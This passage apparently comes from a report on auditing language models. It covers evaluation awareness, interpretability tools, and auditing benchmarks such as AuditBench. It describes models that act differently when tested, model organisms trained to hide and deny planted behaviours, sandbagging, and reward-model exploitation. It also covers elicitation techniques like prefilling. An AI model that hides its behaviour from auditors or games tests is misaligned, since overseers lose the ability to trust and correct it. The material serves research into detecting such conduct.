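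There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which leading models, when asked, sorted transcripts into tests and real use with accuracy well above chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The ability also seems to be spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, identifies the lab as Neo Research and says the models included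 Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

How recognising a test affects behaviour is much less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several results that are hard to reconcile. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A third study changed models' internal sense of being tested, and the size and direction of the effect on behaviour varied by model.

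The best comparison of test behaviour with real use comes from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas auditors usually fear that models will do better when tested. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

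The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because a warning then looks like a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

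Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models showed the more familiar pattern, following the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling a model about monitoring differs from letting it work out that it is being tested, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they mean that an auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the behaviour she recorded.

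One response is to make tests more realistic, for example by replaying anonymised real conversations. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from a simulated tool can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that a test that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Auditors also try to measure how often the model recognised the test. The simplest way is to read its reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks at the internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three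 earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, which readers need to know to adjust the audit's results.

With white-box access, an auditor can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to detect the evaluation. That decision seems reasonable if the auditor has only the recorded pairs.

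The remaining option is to record what the model does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. OpenAI reports that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests missed. Staff noticed because they had limited its use and were monitoring it, so they paused access and wrote new tests based on what they had seen. An outside auditor can't monitor real use this way unless the developer shares its records.

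## What do auditors record when they look inside a model?

A model has no activations until it receives an input. The investigator could look for evaluation awareness in Claude's activations only because the model was processing test prompts. Most interpretability therefore also uses recorded inputs, but each record includes the model's internal state while processing the input, as well as the input and output.

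Auditors mostly record the residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. They usually store it for a few layers and tokens.

For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The recorded input and output don't show whether the model selected "rabbit" before starting the second line or only when it reached the last word. The vector at the line break might show this, because the model computes it before writing the second line.

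### What can the weights show without an input?

An auditor can also study the weights without running the model. In the toy network, she learned which inputs to try by reading them. If she compared them with an older copy, she would see even a change that had not affected any recorded output, such as the weight of 5 becoming 50.

The same comparison between two large models shows whether and where their weights differ, but seldom how the difference affects behaviour. A behaviour usually depends on many weights in many layers, and nobody can yet identify it from a list of changed weights.

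An auditor who has both the original model and a retrained version can instead compare their activations on the same input, which researchers call model diffing. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave an innocuous prompt to a model they had retrained to give risky financial advice and to the original model, then subtracted the original's activations from the retrained model's. A tool that describes activations in words could identify risky finance from the difference. This method needs an input, but the input doesn't have to trigger the behaviour.

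### Tools for reading and changing activations

The main tools differ in what the auditor has to supply besides the recorded example, and in what she gets back.

| Tool | What the auditor supplies | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples with and without some property | A score for that property |
| Logit lens | Nothing more | A ranked list of tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations to train it on | A few active features, which someone must label |
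| Gradient attribution | An output to explain | An estimate of each activation's contribution |
| Circuit tracing | A trained replacement for parts of the model | A graph of the steps leading to the output |
| Activation steering | A direction to add or remove | The output after the change |
| Activation oracle | A question in words | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model | A description in words |

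A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. For the couplet, an auditor could train a probe to distinguish line breaks followed by a line ending in "rabbit" from other line breaks, but she would have to suspect "rabbit" in advance. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

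The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's last step, which scores every token, to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, which may store the same concept in a different direction.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

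J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the current token and all later ones. They multiply the activation by this matrix before applying the model's last step. Suppose an early layer stores "spider" in its 7th number and the final layer stores it in its 12th. The logit lens looks at the 12th number of the early layer and misses it, whereas J_ℓ links the 7th to the 12th. The result is a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

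A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary of directions, known as features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction and each a is its amount, which is usually zero. Training penalizes both approximation errors and heavy use of features. If h = (3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then 5 times the third direction gives h exactly, using one feature instead of two. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. But someone has to label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, and there may be no feature for the concept that matters.

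Gradient attribution multiplies an activation by its gradient to estimate how much the activation contributed to the output. In the toy network, the input (2, 1) gives the first unit an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2, so its estimated contribution is 3 × 2 = 6, which is the whole output. The second unit's activation is 0, so its contribution is 0.

A variant, attribution patching, estimates the effect of copying an activation from one run into another by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. The estimate can be badly wrong near a bend in the function. Before the ReLU, the second unit's value is −1 on (2, 1) and 2 on (1, 3). Copying the 2 into the first run would raise the output from 6 to 16, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Relevance patching keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from a set of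 rules for dividing the output among the parts of each layer. One rule treats a step that rescales the whole vector as multiplication by a fixed number, to make the estimates less erratic in deep models.

Circuit tracing combines features with attribution. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. They ran it on a prompt, estimated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and kept the strongest links as a graph. On the couplet, features for the sound of "it" contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the "rabbit" features contributed to the final word. The model had apparently selected candidate rhymes before writing the second line. But the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues also say their graphs gave satisfying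 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph with activation steering, which Angell and colleagues used to make harmful replies more common. Steering can add a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, or remove the part of h that lies along v. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and added a "green" feature from another poem. These edits changed the probability of the last word only when made at the line break.

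### Turning activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues used theirs as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a prompt and store some of its activations.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each stored vector v.
3. At each placeholder, add v to the oracle's own activation h, rescaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.
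4. Let the oracle answer.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came before a passage. Their training included no activations from a retrained model, but they could still sometimes identify a secret word, such as "tree", that a retrained model hinted at but never wrote.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The auditor would then learn nothing she couldn't have learned by giving the text to another model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes another failure, blind spots, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't put it into words.

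Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the oracle's stated confidence didn't help an auditor sort good answers from bad. Agreement among twenty sampled answers worked much better. If the auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain an activation in text without asking a question about it. The researchers trained one copy of the model to turn an activation h into text and another to turn the text back into an activation ĥ, so as to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

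They applied this method to the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. The text generated from the model's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They then edited this text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

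The same descriptions also referred to earlier lines that were not in the prompt. Such confabulation is common, and its rate stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tries to improve the training signal, which so far has rewarded only recovering individual activations.

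### Is the information used?

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affects the output. If the toy network had a third unit that copied the second input but had an outgoing weight of zero, a probe could read the second input perfectly from that unit, even though the unit would have no effect on the output. To find out whether a model uses some information, the auditor has to change that information in the activations and see whether the output changes.

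Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside models. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then exchanged the two amounts and changed nothing else, and the answer went from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

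In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested which of a model's outputs depended on a concept the lens found in its activations. They gave the model a Spanish passage with various tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, across eight passages, so an auditor could not have told from the lens reading alone which outputs depended on that representation.

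Even within a single direction, one part may affect the answer much more than the rest. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the missing concept by averaging activations from related prompts. They split the probe's direction into a part made of Jacobian-lens directions, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the Jacobian-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from affecting the model through the lens directions. A probe can therefore be accurate mainly because of information that has little effect on the answer.

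A failed swap is harder to interpret. For example, swaps often failed for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or that the lens direction for a number may not match the one the model uses.

### Interventions produce recorded pairs

Each swap gives the auditor two outputs for the same prompt, one with the original activation and one with an altered activation. The auditor records both as input-output pairs, notes the change to the activations among the settings, and judges the internal reading by how the output changed. Lindsey and colleagues call effects on the output the most important check on their graphs. Their method holds some internal values fixed, which guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph but guarantees nothing about the model's output.

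Steering with an edited description can change a model's output even if the original description didn't capture anything the model used. The edited couplet description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have just made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number with a system prompt that indicated a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and steered the model with that edit, it gave more odd numbers than when they steered it in a random direction. Neither word names a number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service, so an outside auditor might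 not have been able to check it.

Tools that inspect a model's internals can also suggest tests that need only black-box access. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, descriptions of the model's internals mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the apparent cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions also led them to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they later found such examples in the data.

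Sometimes auditors can check an internal explanation only with another internal tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The second result makes the explanation more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a predicted change in the output, because both tools are approximations applied to the same model.

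### Can inspection reveal what behaviour hides?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that testers can currently find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Looking inside the model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge it has. The argument about deception is that a capable model could imitate good behaviour in everything it writes, but faking the computation that produces the writing would be much harder.

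Research on evaluation awareness gives some support for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from Opus 4.6, described the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and flagged a transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Making the prompts more realistic lowered this share or left it unchanged. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away.

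The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't give the true frequency of evaluation awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the descriptions showed evaluation awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. The 50 sampled tokens probably missed the short passages where the model mentioned being tested.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects his earlier view that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks people rightly point out the flaws of behavioural tests but overlook equally basic flaws in interpretability. The tools introduce errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check a reading against. It is also very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism,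 because researchers could always have missed one. He still wants auditors to use interpretability alongside other methods, since its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

One commenter replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations covered at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they were meant to explain. Nanda added that a reconstruction can look complete while its exact numerical values carry information nobody has interpreted.

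Someone cited a deception probe that was 95% to 99% accurate. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations and on new generations of models.

A stronger objection to relying on behaviour is that both a safe model and a dangerous one can be consistent with the same recorded behaviour. Nanda's argument doesn't answer this objection. Another commenter suspected that behavioural methods look better in research than they would in practice, because companies train commercial models heavily to sound friendly, while researchers put much less effort into how their test models come across. Nanda agreed in principle.

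The 2026 tools came after the post, but they do little to help auditors prove that something is absent from a model. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the model wrapped lines of text at about the right column, which requires tracking their length, but the Jacobian lens showed no numbers. The lens is also mostly limited to concepts that fit in one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, so their descriptions could miss it. Finding nothing suspicious with these tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

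Nanda has since moved towards simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. He also says his team no longer aims for a complete understanding of a model.

Auditors also have to convince other people, and one commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could be convinced by non-behavioural evidence. Interventions on a model's internals may help, because they can turn an internal reading into behaviour others can see. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations during safety tests. When they removed these concepts, the model in some cases behaved maliciously.

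## Which methods find hidden behaviours in test models?

If an auditor reports that a model has no hidden behaviour, usually nobody can check whether she is right. Researchers avoid this problem by using test models, also called model organisms. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors identify it. Some models reveal the behaviour when asked, so researchers usually also train them not to.

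### An auditing game with human teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If it scores some replies higher than people would, a chatbot can learn to give those replies instead of the ones people prefer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that an outside reviewer can't recognise the errors from outputs alone, because Marks and colleagues made them up. They also trained the model not to admit to exploiting the errors, and in a simple test in that paper, an open copy of the model never did.

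Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that interpretability tools had let auditors succeed in earlier auditing exercises, but only by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Auditors without access to the training data could not have succeeded that way.

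People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced human players with investigator agents, which are language models that use tools to question another model and report what they find.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench has 56 test models, four for each of 14 behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

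Half of the models learned their behaviour by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it by training on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which researchers observed PRISM-4 behaving that way.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them into replies that did not reveal the hidden behaviour. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned to imitate the rewritten replies. Those trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learned to avoid the original confessions, and they confessed less often.

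In the original KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models learned to finish their own replies and then make up the user's next message. The team found the error by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. The results below come from experiments they repeated after correcting the data and retraining the affected models.

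The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always set a system prompt and hold conversations with the test model, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. The agent audits every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

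Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. An agent that makes one correct accusation and nine wrong ones gets full marks. The 896 audits are also far from independent because they involve only 14 behaviours, so a difference of a few percentage points between two tools may not hold for other behaviours.

### Black-box tools

Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the model:

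- **Prefilling.** The agent writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues from there.
- **Sampling the user's turn.** A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. The agent ends its input with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's next message. Training against confession mostly concerns what the model writes as the assistant, so it may not carry over to the user's part.
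- **Text completion.** The agent leaves out the markers altogether and lets the model continue a piece of plain text.

All three need only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat service may not offer these options, in which case an outside auditor would have to ask the developer for them.

Each tool also has a version with a helper model. The agent can give the helper a hint, such as "politics". The helper then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the test model on them and returns all the recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. The agent can read these instead of thinking of each input itself.

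### The AuditBench results

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or text completion, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User's turn with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

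The three black-box tools helped only when a helper model generated the inputs, but then they beat everything else. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four groups of models are equally large, it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Text completion suits models trained on documents about their own behaviour because they may well write something similar when asked to continue a plain text.

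White-box tools helped only on models trained on documents and then with SFT, where the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, averaged over five white-box tools. For models trained on conversations and then with SFT, it stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to internals, since most of these tools read activations from 50 fixed prompts, while the helpers could write new inputs on request.

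Success rates differed greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 each with prefilling and with text completion using a helper. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. But when the agent used a helper to sample the user's turn, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of another.

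The models trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. If a real model's hidden behaviour is as hard to find as theirs, AuditBench gives little reason to prefer any of the tools to chat alone.

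### Why doesn't good evidence always help the agent?

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper versions avoid both problems by supplying many inputs at once.

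A tool can also distract the agent. The summaries in the table come from Petri, a program that turns written scenarios into test conversations, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified a model that defers to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

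The hardest step for the agents is thinking of the right explanation. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the truth, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. For a model that becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation, the summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. A better agent might therefore get more out of the same tools, including the white-box ones, and the ranking in the table could change.

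### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Black-box methods also did better in an earlier comparison. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one gave answers that assumed the user's gender. A smaller language model then guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool's output.

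With prompts that were direct requests for the secret, prefilling and sampling the user's turn succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Guessing the gender at random would succeed half the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret. Almost no method worked for the secret word, because training had suppressed that English word. Prefilling did better with a request for the word in another language.

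White-box tools did better on ordinary questions, where the model had to use the secret to answer, and raised the success rate in most settings. As a control, the team applied the same tools to the original models, which had never learned the secrets. The tools gave no improvement on these models, except a small one for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something that the training had added.

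### Where white-box methods win

White-box methods have done better in several newer comparisons. The clearest case is the auditing game in Anthropic's page on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The test model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to name the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

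Another approach is to train the model to report its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, start from a base model M and proceed as follows:

1. Train many copies of M, each with a different known behaviour. Copy i is M + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the change to its weights.
2. Train a single add-on A, a small set of extra weights, so that every copy describes its own behaviour when asked. If x is a question and y the correct description, A is chosen to minimize the average of −log p(y | x) under the model M + Δᵢ + A.
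3. Have the copies produce more descriptions, and train A to prefer accurate ones to invented ones.
4. Attach A to a model with an unknown behaviour, and ask.

On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because the corrected AuditBench results give 58.0% for the best black-box tool. The two papers therefore probably used different versions of the models.

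Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with an open copy of the model from the 2025 game. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never disclosed that it was trying to please a reward model. They then tested two models trained to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably in an earlier auditing game. With the add-on, 33.0% of their answers mentioned sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from similar models that didn't sandbag. An auditor could use this difference as a warning sign but couldn't rely on any single answer.

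The method works best for behaviours that a model learned after the add-on was trained. The model described two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers when it learned them after that training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the base model. An auditor who receives only a developer's finished model is in the second situation, because any hidden behaviour is already in the model when the auditor trains the add-on.

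Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look at how quickly a model learns a behaviour instead of asking about it. They train the model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random share p of the weights. If e(p) measures how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts, they calculate

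R = e(p) ÷ e(1)

where e(1) is the result of updating all the weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation should need fewer weights to start showing it everywhere, so its R should be higher. The share matters a great deal. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model does.

The method was tested on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. Ten black-box attacks, based on prefilling or a different persona, couldn't tell the two apart. After 5% of the weights were trained, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. The method also distinguished the smaller Qwen3-14B versions of seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model.

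The auditor needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, which an AuditBench agent doesn't get, so this result can't be ranked against the others. The method can confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

### Does the training of the test model decide the result?

In AuditBench, how a model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent had. Cywiński and colleagues found a similar effect. For an earlier draft of their paper, they trained two kinds of model on small datasets that were entirely about the secret. This left strong traces of the secret in the activations, which made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

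Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a test model should show the planted behaviour, remain about as capable as the original model, and produce text and internal computations similar to the original's on unrelated prompts. Most earlier work reported little beyond the first of these criteria. Training had considerably damaged some published models. In one set, the models learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. If an auditor fails to find the planted behaviour in such a model, the cause may be this damage rather than how well the behaviour is hidden.

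In another set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed more about a quirk when the model was closer to the original in general knowledge, chat quality and style of reasoning. Damage to a test model can therefore make a white-box tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

The fixes can conflict. Wang and colleagues found that adding general chat data, as Cywiński and colleagues had done, made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to average the weights of the trained model, W₁, with those of the original, W₀:

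W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 0.8, one of the models still gave the planted biased answer about as often as before, but at 0.6 and below it gave that answer too rarely to be useful.

To see how this affects audits, they trained a small open model to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An investigator agent audited each of 163 versions three times. The agent started with ten of the model's biased answers and could then ask it questions and use white-box tools.

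The agent tended to succeed more often without white-box tools on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often. For each model, Wang and colleagues calculated the share of biased answers whose reasoning openly used the patient's sex, age or race. The rank correlation between this share and black-box success was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. The agent could read the reasoning, so a high black-box score may show mainly that the bias is stated openly in the test models' reasoning.

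The benefit of white-box tools also depended on the bias. All three tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect of realism varied too. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the bias about women in models with better chat quality. These are correlations across models trained in different ways, so they don't show that realism itself makes a bias easier or harder to find.

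### From test models to real ones

Test models get their behaviour from a short, narrow round of training, while a real model might acquire a fault gradually over months of training on many tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so real faults may be harder to find. White-box tools would probably be affected most. Black-box tools also have an advantage on test models, because some of these models were trained on documents that in effect describe them.

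A little evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Other researchers had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the weights they were training, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours. This fits the earlier findings, though safety training may also make a model slower to learn to recommend drugs, regardless of what behaviours it hides.

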